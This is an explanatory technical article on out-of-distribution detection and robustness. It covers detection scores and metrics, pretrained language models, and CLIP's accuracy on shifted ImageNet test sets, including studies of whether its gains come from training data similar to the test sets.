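# Whether web-scale pretraining made out-of-distribution detection obsolete or ill-posed

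## What out-of-distribution detection set out to do

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether a new input is of a kind that a machine-learning model's training did not cover, so that the system can refuse it or hand it to a person. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which give each picture one name from a fixed list. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give the example of a food classifier to which a user uploads a selfie. The list contains only dishes, so any name the classifier returns is wrong, and it should reject the picture. The same failure in a self-driving car could kill someone, so they say the system should warn the driver and hand over control.

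Most classifiers rely on what Yang and colleagues call the closed-world assumption, that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. A distribution here means how often each kind of input occurs with its correct label. Laboratory test sets usually satisfy the assumption because researchers draw them from the same collection as the training set, but pictures sent by users or taken on roads often violate it.

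### Origins in AI safety

Dario Amodei and colleagues put the problem on the safety agenda in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which set out five research problems about accidents with AI systems. Their running example is a cleaning robot that does harm in an office with the harsh cleaning materials it found useful on factory floors, and that tries to wash a pet with soap, having never seen one before. They worried most that such mistakes come without warning. A speech recognizer trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones but is often highly confident in its wrong transcriptions, as several of them had seen in their own systems. When a medical classifier gives a wrong diagnosis with high confidence, the case does not reach the doctor who might have caught the mistake.

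Amodei and colleagues stated the aim with two distributions, *p*₀ for training and *p*\* for use. A good system should often perform well on *p*\*, and it should also signal when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a human. They discussed several ways to achieve good performance on *p*\*, including training on many distributions at once in the hope that a model that handles all of them will also handle a new one. Web-scale pretraining, in which a general model is trained on hundreds of millions or more images or documents scraped from the internet, is about the furthest anyone has taken this idea. Amodei and colleagues thought that a developer who trained on many distributions would still need to detect situations that the training data had missed.

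A few months later Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, turned the worry into a measurable task. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), they also coined the name. They began from the way a neural classifier produces its confidence. For each class *k* on its list the network computes a number *z*ₖ, called a logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

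$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The probabilities add up to one for any input *x*, with no option for "none of these". The exponential also exaggerates differences between logits. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 0.67; with logits of 6, 3 and 0, it gets 0.95. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%.

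They separated two questions that later writers often merge: whether the classifier is about to make an error, and whether the input comes from a different distribution than the training data. The answers can differ, since a model may misclassify an ordinary photograph and may classify a strange one correctly.

### The terms

In-distribution (ID) means drawn from a reference distribution, and out-of-distribution (OOD) means drawn from a different one. Neither term means anything until the reference is named. Traditionally, it is the distribution that produced the training data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a standard benchmark for detectors, observed that earlier papers, including the founding ones, had left the definition out. They proposed a strict version: a distribution is OOD relative to the reference if practically all of its probability lies in a region where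 the reference has practically none. Pictures of cars, for example, are OOD relative to a dataset of labelled animals. Under this definition, two distributions that differ but overlap appreciably, such as street scenes at noon and street scenes through a whole day, are not OOD to each other. Many papers use a looser definition, in which any distribution other than the reference counts as OOD.

Inputs can depart from the reference in two ways. In covariate shift, their style or quality changes but the correct labels stay the same, as in a change from photographs to sketches. In semantic shift, they belong to classes that are not among the model's possible answers. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates both with driving. Driving at night is a covariate shift, in which the categories are familiar but the system may still perform worse. A bicycle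 is a semantic shift for a system that has no category for it. The two kinds of shift can occur together.

OOD generalization, or robustness to distribution shift, means giving correct answers on OOD inputs. OOD detection means deciding whether each input is OOD. Yang and colleagues note that researchers mostly use covariate shift to test generalization and semantic shift to test detection, because a robust model may recognize a sketched dog as a dog, but it cannot label a bicycle correctly if "bicycle" is not one of its classes. The benchmark of Zhang and colleagues therefore counts a blurry photograph of a dog as ID for a classifier that has a class for dogs, while a researcher who studies robustness would call the same photograph OOD. Much of the disagreement over whether pretraining "solved OOD" comes from this double use of the term, because evidence that a model classifies sketches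 correctly shows that it generalizes, but not what it does with a bicycle.

Researchers also grade OOD inputs as near or far, roughly by how much they resemble the ID data. When the ID data is CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues count pictures of other objects, such as apples or bottles, as near-OOD, and house numbers, textures and scenery as far-OOD. For larger collections with a thousand varied classes, they found no clear line by meaning, so they sorted the OOD sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors, and "near" there means little more than "hard to detect". *Near OOD Detection for Vision-Language Prompt Learning with Contrastive Logit Score* (2024) instead defines near-OOD inputs as new classes from the same domain and far-OOD inputs as those from other domains. Readers therefore can't safely compare near-OOD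 figures from two papers without checking which sets each paper used.

### Scores and thresholds

The standard procedure has changed little since 2016. Researchers train a classifier on in-distribution data, choose a function that scores how familiar each input is, and set a threshold. The classifier handles inputs that score above the threshold, and the system rejects the rest. Methods differ mainly in the scoring function.

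The simplest is the one that Hendrycks and Gimpel offered as a baseline, the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \, p(k \mid x)$$

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) can reach 91% on noise, so it is misleading taken alone. But they found it useful for comparison, since it tends to be lower on wrong and OOD examples than on correct ones. The method needs no retraining and no examples of OOD data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) reject the whole family of methods to which MSP belongs, but they concede that simple scores like it still tend to match the best results on newer benchmarks.

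The other classic score looks inside the network. Before it computes logits, a network turns the input into a list of numbers, its features, written *f*(*x*). Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, reasoned that an abnormal input can lie far from every known class and still land well on one side of the boundary between two of them, where the softmax gives high confidence. They therefore measured distance to the classes directly. From the training data they computed the average feature vector μ_c of each class *c*, and one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how widely the features spread around those averages in each direction. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

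$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \; -\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales distance by the usual spread of the features. If the features vary independently, a displacement of 2 units along a direction with variance 4 adds 1 to the squared distance, while the same displacement along a direction with variance 0.25 adds 16. By this measure, an input is unfamiliar when it deviates in ways that training examples of its nearest class rarely do.

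### Measuring a detector

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector ranks a random ID input as more familiar than a random OOD input. Suppose a detector gives three ID inputs the scores 0.98, 0.90 and 0.60, and two OOD inputs the scores 0.70 and 0.55, where a higher score means more familiar. The ID input has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.60 and 0.70, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

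The AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it is useful for comparing methods but a rather poor guide to how a detector performs in use. To measure that, papers report FPR@95, the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. In the small example, the detector has to accept all three ID inputs, so the threshold can be no higher than 0.60. The detector then also accepts the OOD input at 0.70, and FPR@95 is 50%.

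A detector can look excellent on the first measure and mediocre on the second. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) tested MSP on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with cropped pictures of other objects and scenes as the OOD set. The AUROC was 0.953, yet the detector accepted 34.7% of the OOD pictures at the 95% setting. The paper's refinement, ODIN, which flattens the softmax and changes each picture slightly before scoring it, cut that share to 4.3%. Lee and colleagues reported a similar improvement with house numbers as the OOD set. MSP accepted about 68% of them, the plain Mahalanobis score about 45%, and a version with two further refinements under 4%. These figures probably overstate how well the newer methods work, because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, both papers tuned their settings on samples from the test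 sets, which nobody can do in deployment.

On near-OOD data the old baseline remains weak. *RankOOD* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88 for it on three image benchmarks, with an FPR@95 of 48% to 55%. Some benchmarks, including OpenOOD, treat OOD rather than ID as the positive class, so their FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Under either convention, the baseline misclassifies about half of the inputs in one of the two groups.

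Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. If one input in a thousand is OOD and the threshold accepts 95% of the others, even a detector that catches every OOD input raises about fifty false alarms for each one.

### Pretraining, ImageNet and CLIP

All of these experiments assumed a classifier with a modest training set of known origin. Pretraining weakened that assumption. A developer first trains a network on a large general dataset, then fine-tunes it by continuing the training on a smaller set of labelled examples for the task at hand. In computer vision, the general dataset was usually ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes it as about 14.2 million images under 21,841 concepts, which paid crowdworkers checked by hand. Researchers mostly use "ImageNet" to mean the subset from the annual competition,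 which has 1,000 classes and some 1.3 million training photographs from Flickr and other search engines.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained without hand-labelled images. Radford, Kim and colleagues collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). To get wide coverage, they searched for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, and took at most 20,000 pairs for each. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and both turn their input into a vector in the same space. Each training batch contains *N* = 32,768 pairs. The networks compute the similarity of every image to every caption in the batch, and training raises the *N* similarities between real pairs and lowers the other *N*² − *N*. CLIP thus learns to pick out each image's caption from the 32,768 in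 the batch.

The trained model can classify images from class names alone, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for each class, typically "A photo of a {label}.", and the text network turns the captions into vectors. CLIP compares the image with each caption vector, multiplies the similarities by a learned factor and applies a softmax. It reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard network that was trained on the labelled ImageNet photographs. CLIP also lost much less accuracy than such networks when the style of the pictures changed.

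The classifier still uses a softmax, however, so the probabilities add up to one over whatever names the user supplied. Radford and colleagues capped the learned factor at 100. At that cap, if the only options are "car" and "truck", and a picture of a dog has a similarity of 0.22 to the caption for "car" and 0.19 to the caption for "truck", "car" gets a probability of 0.95. The meaning of "in-distribution" has changed, because the user of a zero-shot classifier has no training set for the task. The term could refer to the 400 million pairs or to the list of names, and the dog is in-distribution under the first meaning but not the second.

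OpenAI released CLIP but kept its training pairs private, so outsiders could not check which images it had been trained on. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built a public counterpart. They took images from Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages, along with the descriptive text that web authors attach to them, and used CLIP itself to discard pairs whose image and text did not match. That removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion pairs, of which 2.32 billion are in English. Models trained on a subset of 400 million pairs, LAION-400M, performed nearly as well as OpenAI's. Much of the later evidence depends on researchers being able to search LAION for their test images.

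These developments led to two claims about out-of-distribution detection. The first is that it is obsolete because models pretrained on much of the web handle inputs that would have caused earlier models to fail, so a separate detector adds little. The second is that it is ill-posed, either because the standard scores could never determine whether an input comes from a different distribution, as Li and colleagues argue, or because that question no longer has a definite answer once the training data include most of the web.

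## How pretrained models fared under classical dataset shifts

Out-of-distribution detectors flag unfamiliar inputs because a model will probably get them wrong. If a pretrained model recognizes sketches about as well as photographs, flagging sketches prevents few errors, and a system that rejects flagged inputs discards correct answers. The argument that pretraining made detection obsolete therefore depends on how accurate pretrained models remain when their inputs shift. Researchers tested this first on text and then on images, where the results were more striking.

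### Language models in 2020

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared pretrained transformers with earlier language models. The transformers were BERT and its relatives, which learn from billions of words of general text before a developer fine-tunes them on a task. The simplest earlier model was a bag of words, which ignores word order. Others used ready-made word vectors from word2vec or GloVe, and either averaged them or fed them to a convolutional network (ConvNet) or an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time.

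Hendrycks and colleagues built their tests from seven existing datasets. They split some by metadata, such as the type of restaurant under review, and paired others with a similar dataset from a different source. They trained each model on one part and tested it on both. Here ID means the part used for training on the task, regardless of what was in the pretraining data. The table gives some of their results, with the ID score first and the OOD score second. The first two rows show the correlation between the model's ratings of sentence similarity and human ratings, multiplied by 100, and the others show accuracy in percent.

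| Training data → shifted test data | LSTM (word2vec) | ConvNet (word2vec) | BERT Base | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions → video captions | 75.7 → 38.3 | 81.8 → 62.0 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| Headlines → other news sentences | 66.2 → −1.9 | 67.4 → 9.8 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 91.3 → 75.5 |
| Long amateur film reviews → short expert ones | 89.9 → 63.7 | 91.0 → 83.0 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
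| Short expert film reviews → long amateur ones | 87.5 → 78.0 | 85.3 → 81.0 | 91.9 → 87.5 | 95.6 → 92.8 |
| American → Chinese restaurant reviews | 88.0 → 87.2 | 89.6 → 88.6 | 90.8 → 91.0 | 93.0 → 90.8 |

The transformers had the largest advantage where the older models failed. On the shift from headlines to other news sentences, the LSTM's ratings no longer correlated with human ratings, while RoBERTa's still had a correlation of 0.755. RoBERTa's correlation fell by almost 16 points, however, so pretraining had not removed the problem. When the cuisine changed in restaurant reviews, nearly every model held up and the LSTM's performance fell less than RoBERTa's, which suggests that this was hardly a shift at all. BERT Base also held up on shifts between men's, women's and baby clothing in Amazon product reviews, but it performed poorly on the shift from baby clothing to music.

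Some of the drops reflect the test sets more than the models. In a reading test built from CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, an older model trained on CNN fell from 39.0% to 29.7% on the *Daily Mail*. After training on the *Daily Mail* instead, that model and every transformer except RoBERTa scored higher on CNN than on the *Daily Mail*, and RoBERTa scored the same on both, so the *Daily Mail* questions were probably harder.

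Larger models were not reliably more robust. The gap between ID and OOD scores was no smaller for larger versions of BERT and the related model ALBERT, and on the headline shift BERT Large lost 24.7 points while BERT Base lost 17.1. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, sometimes hurt. The distilled model DistilBERT lost 10.2 points from CNN to the *Daily Mail*, compared with 6.6 for BERT Base, although it gained accuracy on eight of the twelve restaurant shifts. More varied pretraining data did seem to help, since RoBERTa was trained on more text than BERT and was more robust. But the amount of text cannot be the whole explanation, because GloVe's vectors were trained on about 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and BERT on only about 3 billion.

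Hendrycks and colleagues also tested detection, using the maximum softmax probability as the score. They tested classifiers trained on short film reviews on text from five unrelated datasets, including newsgroup posts about motorcycles and computer hardware. The AUROC averaged over the five datasets was 0.49 to 0.73 for the older models and 0.83 to 0.89 for the transformers. On the newsgroup posts, the bag-of-words model had an AUROC of 0.17, far below chance, meaning it was usually more confident about one of these posts than about a film review. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the older models as frequently worse than chance. By AUROC, this was true of six of the 35 pairings of an older model with a dataset, four of them on the newsgroup posts.

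Pretraining reduced the need for a detector and also made the simplest detector work better, but the two gains did not always go together. RoBERTa generalized better than BERT Large on most of the shifts, yet with a threshold that caught 95% of the unrelated texts, it falsely flagged 43.0% of ordinary film reviews, compared with 30.5% for BERT Large. Both rates are too high for most practical uses.

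In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) tested how well most of the same models cope with wrong training labels. They flipped a share of the labels in two film-review datasets, left the test reviews unchanged, and ranked the models by how little their accuracy moved as the share changed. LSTMs came first and transformers third of four groups, ahead only of ConvNets. With 30% of the labels flipped, the best transformer result in their comparison by group fell from 94.3% to 80.4%, while the best LSTM result fell only from 86.3% to 82.9%. However, a fuller table of each model's maximum accuracy has RoBERTa at 88.7% and BERT Large at 88.0% at the same noise level, still ahead of every older model, so the evidence for a reversal is weaker than the ranking suggests. Ranking by stability also favours models that were mediocre to begin with,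 such as one that averages word2vec vectors and stayed near 80% at most noise levels. Wrong labels in training are also a different problem from unfamiliar inputs in use, though the experiment does count against a general claim that pretraining makes a model robust to everything.

### Separating robustness from accuracy

Pretrained models usually score higher on the standard test too, and a model that is better in general will tend to be better on shifted data. To separate the two effects, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined effective robustness as accuracy on a shifted test set beyond what is predicted from accuracy on the standard test set:

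$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model *f* on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β is the prediction. To obtain β, they plotted the two accuracies of many ordinary models on a logit scale, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and fitted a straight line. These models were all trained on the standard ImageNet photographs without any robustness technique. The logit scale stretches the range near 0% and 100%, and a straight line fit best on it.

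As an invented example, suppose that ordinary models' odds of a correct answer on the shifted test are a quarter of their odds on the standard test. This relationship plots as a straight line on the logit scale. A model with 80% accuracy on the standard test has odds of 4 to 1, so its predicted odds on the shifted test are 1 to 1, or 50% accuracy.

| Invented model | Standard test | Shifted test | Predicted on shifted test | Effective robustness |
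|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Pretrained, zero-shot | 80% | 68% | 50% | 18 points |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 90% | 70% | 69.2% | 0.8 points |

The fine-tuned model is the most accurate on both tests, but it has almost no effective robustness, because an ordinary model that scores 90% on the standard test would do nearly as well under the shift. Taori and colleagues therefore wanted relative robustness reported alongside effective robustness. Relative robustness is the change in accuracy under the shift that a technique produces, which is 2 points between the second and third rows.

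They applied the measure to 204 ImageNet models. Most techniques meant to improve robustness helped only against artificial changes such as added noise or blur, and gave little or no effective robustness on new, unmodified photographs. Training on much more data was the main exception, but its effect was small and uneven. On a fresh version of the ImageNet test set, one model trained on 300 million additional images had an effective robustness of 1.1 points, while another trained on the same collection had −0.23. As of mid-2020, there was little evidence that scale would solve the problem for images.

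*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) showed how general the pattern was. The study trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, on data that included small pictures of objects, satellite images and wildlife photographs. On many shifts, a plot of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy placed all the models close to one line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newer imitation of it, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in OOD accuracy, after a rescaling much like Taori's. A different architecture, longer training or more data from the same source moved a model along the line but hardly ever off it. If that held for every shift, the only way to raise OOD accuracy would be to raise ID accuracy.

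Their simplified mathematical model helps to explain both the line and how pretraining might break it. There are two classes, whose inputs form round clouds in *d* dimensions, centred on μ and −μ, with spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ picks the class from the sign of θᵀ*x*. The shift multiplies the centres by α and the spread by γ, and also moves the two centres a distance *b* in opposite directions along a randomly chosen direction Δ. If Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, the accuracies before and after the shift satisfy

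$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{b}{\gamma\sigma}\cos(\theta,\Delta)$$

The first term is the line, with slope α/γ. The second depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. Training on ID data alone gives no information about Δ, and two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. With *d* = 100,000, the cosine is typically about 0.003, so all such classifiers lie near the line, however they were trained. Miller and colleagues point out that pretraining data from elsewhere could contain information about Δ. The cosine can then be clearly positive, which puts the model above the line, so extra robustness in this setting comes from training data that reflect the shift.

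The line has exceptions. When Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue slides and tested them on slides from a new hospital, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95%. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy. In such cases, predicting OOD accuracy from the standard test is useless, and so is any effective robustness computed from that prediction.

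### CLIP on the ImageNet shifts

CLIP broke the pattern on ImageNet. Radford and colleagues tested it on seven sets of natural shifts, meaning collections of new images as opposed to altered copies of old ones. Five of them became the standard tests, and each changes something different:

- **ImageNetV2** repeats the procedure that produced the original test set as closely as possible, so only small differences in collection remain.
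- **ImageNet-R** contains renditions, such as paintings and sculptures, of 200 ImageNet classes.
- **ImageNet-Sketch** replaces the photographs with sketches.
- **ObjectNet** shows objects in a variety of scenes, and 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's.
- **ImageNet-A** consists of photographs from 200 classes that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

The next table compares the best zero-shot CLIP model with the same model after Radford and colleagues trained a classifier on its features using ImageNet's labelled photographs. The last two columns show the strongest earlier systems, both of which also learned from ImageNet's labels. Noisy Student used 300 million additional images, and FixResNeXt was pretrained on about a billion Instagram pictures. All figures are accuracy in percent.

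| Test set | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP, fitted to ImageNet | Noisy Student | FixResNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 85.4 | 88.3 | 86.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1 | 75.9 | 80.2 | 78.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9 | 84.2 | 74.7 | 80.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2 | 57.4 | 47.6 | 59.1 |
| ObjectNet | 72.3 | 66.2 | 68.5 | 57.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2 | 75.3 | 84.9 | 68.4 |

Only ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch use all 1,000 classes, so only their scores can be compared directly with those in the first row. Zero-shot CLIP lost 16 points from photographs to sketches, while Noisy Student lost nearly 41. Across all seven datasets, Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift by up to 75%. That change is much larger than the one or two points Taori and colleagues had measured for earlier models on ImageNetV2.

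The results on ImageNet-R are the best argument against detectors. Every picture in the set is OOD relative to ImageNet's photographs, so a perfect detector would reject them all. CLIP classifies 88.9% of them correctly, so that detector would reject eight right answers for each wrong one. For sketches, the ratio is only about three to two, and a developer might still want a warning. But a useful warning would flag the individual sketches that CLIP gets wrong, which a detector that recognizes sketches as a group cannot do.

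This case covers only covariate shift, since every picture in these sets shows something on CLIP's list of class names. Even there, the results are more mixed than the overall figure suggests. Noisy Student beat CLIP on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, and FixResNeXt came within about a point of it on sketches. Some of CLIP's advantage came from the freedom to choose class names. One of the two video sets has a "person" class, but ImageNet doesn't, so earlier models had to use "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver" instead, while CLIP could use "person" itself. Tailoring class names to each test set raised average effective robustness by 5 points, nearly all of it from a few sets. On CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues found two CLIP models only slightly above the usual line, and below the line formed by ImageNet classifiers that had never trained on CIFAR-10 either.

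### The effect of fine-tuning

Developers seldom deploy a general model without adapting it to their task, and adaptation can erode the advantage. The second CLIP column in the table shows an early sign of this. Radford and colleagues left CLIP's network as it was and fitted only a simple classifier on top. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, which they equated with about three years of progress in the field, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. ImageNetV2, the set most like the original, improved by 5.8 points. With the same class names before and after, accuracy fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet, 2.8 on sketches and 1.9 on ImageNet-A. (The larger difference for ObjectNet in the table arises because the zero-shot figure uses that dataset's own names.)

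The effective robustness was almost entirely gone, as with the third model in the invented example. CLIP adapted with 16 labelled photographs per class only matched the zero-shot version on ImageNet and was already less robust.

The fitted model lost little accuracy in absolute terms, and anyone working mostly with ordinary photographs would prefer it. But its standard test score became a worse guide to its performance on other images, as the accuracy gap between photographs and sketches grew from 16 points to 28. A developer who had checked only its accuracy on photographs would be more surprised by its accuracy on sketches. Silent failures like this were the original reason for wanting a detector, so fine-tuning restores part of the need for one that zero-shot CLIP had seemed to remove.

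Later work with full fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole network, found a smaller loss of robustness. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) compared zero-shot models from several pretraining collections with versions fine-tuned on ImageNet and found that the fine-tuned models were less robust on the five sets, though their robustness remained significant. The paper cites Kumar and colleagues (2022) and Wortsman and colleagues (2022) for the same decrease. The effect does not depend on captions either. Miller and colleagues studied models pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned for other tasks. Models for small object pictures and satellite images returned to the ordinary line, while models for wildlife photographs followed a different one. They suggested that ImageNet's varied camera angles help with a new wildlife camera but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly overhead.

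By 2024, it was well established that zero-shot CLIP had an advantage on natural shifts of ImageNet and that this advantage was narrow. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) confirmed that every CLIP model it tested had more effective robustness than standard ImageNet models on these shifts, but CLIP generally did no better on the rest of the benchmark. The models tested are several generations older than those of 2026, so the results are evidence about what pretraining changes, not about the error rate of a current system. How far the benefit extends to other shifts depends on its cause. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributed the benefit to the training images, because models trained with captions on ImageNet's own images were no more robust than ordinary classifiers.

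## Whether the gains come from generalizing or from having seen the test domains

CLIP classified sketches, paintings and sculptures much better than models trained on ImageNet's photographs. One possible explanation is that it learned what a dog looks like in a way that carries over to styles missing from its training data. Another is that it trained on enough drawings of dogs, since the web is full of them. If the first explanation is right, CLIP should also handle other unfamiliar styles, and a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs is less necessary. If the second is right, CLIP does well on sketches because they were in its training data, and it may fail on whatever is missing from the web, much as older models failed on sketches. Between 2022 and 2025, several groups retrained CLIP on controlled collections of images to test which explanation was right.

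### Captions, loss or data

Alex Fang and colleagues ran the first systematic tests in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They considered five differences between CLIP and an ordinary ImageNet classifier that might explain CLIP's robustness: the 400 million training images, the kind of images these were, the captions used in place of class labels, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss, which trains the model to match images with captions. They compared the models by effective robustness.

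"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" separated the effect of captions from the effect of images by using one set of images with both captions and labels. Many of ImageNet's photographs came from Flickr, so the study recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of the 1.2 million training images. This text contained the class name for 94% of the images. The study then trained a CLIP model on the images and text, and an ordinary classifier with the same image network on the images and labels. On most of the shifted test sets, both models fell on roughly the same line when their accuracy was plotted against ImageNet accuracy, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the CLIP model from OpenAI's text network, which had already learned from 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

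In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues removed the language model but kept the web images. They used YFCC-15M, a collection of 14.8 million Flickr images with English text, on which CLIP training does produce extra robustness. They started with a network trained on the images alone using SimCLR, which learns by matching differently altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the text for ImageNet class names, kept the 11% of images with exactly one match, and fine-tuned the network on these as an ordinary classifier. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the full collection with captions.

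The other candidates did not explain the robustness either. Across more than a hundred combinations of prompts and class names, effective robustness changed only as much as it would from mixing random guesses into the answers. Contrastive methods trained on ImageNet's images gave little or no robustness. Taori and colleagues had already found that training set size does not change effective robustness if the kind of data stays the same. The remaining explanation was the kind of images in the training set.

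The case against captions is fairly strong, because the comparison used identical images. But the best model trained on the recovered captions reached only 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on sketches, far below OpenAI's best model. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) notes that the experiments covered only this low range of accuracy, and still describes the source of CLIP's robustness as an open question. YFCC and ImageNet also differ in subjects, composition and style, and Fang and colleagues did not establish which of these differences matters. Their result is compatible both with a model that generalizes from varied photographs and with one that has seen many drawings.

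### Choosing the baseline

The size of CLIP's advantage also depends on which standard test is used to calculate its effective robustness, meaning how far its accuracy on a shifted test exceeds the accuracy predicted from the standard one. Earlier studies used ImageNet's test set, although CLIP had not trained on ImageNet. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC-15M, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models generally looked more robust when the prediction was based on ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when it was based on accuracy on held-out YFCC images. A model tends to score lower on a standard test that does not match its training data, which lowers the prediction for the shifted test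 and makes it easier to exceed.

Shi and colleagues therefore used two standard tests at once, one for each training collection:

$$\mathrm{logit}(\hat{a}_{\text{shifted}}) = w_1\,\mathrm{logit}(a_1) + w_2\,\mathrm{logit}(a_2) + b$$

Here *a*₁ is accuracy on ImageNet, *a*₂ is accuracy on images held out from the web collection, and *â* is the predicted accuracy under shift. They labelled the web images automatically by matching captions to ImageNet class names and fitted the weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* to about a hundred models.

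The second test set made a large difference for LAION. Among 107 models trained on ImageNet, LAION or a mixture, ImageNet accuracy alone accounted for 22% of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy. Adding accuracy on the second test set raised this to 98%. It also reduced the LAION models' effective robustness, averaged over four shifted test sets, from 5.96 points to zero. The prediction was fitted partly to these models, so testing it on models left out of the fit is a stricter check. For downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION, which were left out, the average fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although it was still 7.5 points on ImageNet-R.

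Shi and colleagues concluded that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust, in this sense, than standard classifiers. CLIP still classifies sketches better than an ImageNet model does, but its accuracy on them is about what one would expect of a model that does well on pictures like LAION's. Some of those pictures are probably sketches, and Shi and colleagues remarked that test sets such as ImageNet-Sketch might be less OOD for models trained on web data than for ImageNet classifiers. Their method requires knowing what data a model was trained on, so outsiders cannot apply it to OpenAI's own CLIP models.

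### Removing near copies

CLIP might even have trained on the test pictures. This is called sample contamination: the training data contain copies or near copies of test items. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, measured it with the image network of an existing CLIP model. The similarity *s* of two images is the cosine of the angle between the vectors that the network gives them. The similarity of a test image *t*ᵢ to a whole training set *D* is its similarity to the nearest image in that set:

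$$s_i(D) = \max_{x \in D} \; s(t_i, x)$$

A search for near duplicates of the 50,889 images in ImageNet-Sketch found matches for 1,553 of them (3.1%) in LAION-400M, but for only 18 in ImageNet's training set. For the ordinary photographs in the standard ImageNet test set, ImageNet's training set had the greater overlap, with near duplicates of 2.7% of the images, compared with 0.14% in LAION-400M.

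Similarity also predicted accuracy. CLIP correctly classified about 35% of the sketches whose nearest LAION image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate in LAION. So even for a model trained on web data, distance from the training set helped predict errors, and detectors depend on that relationship.

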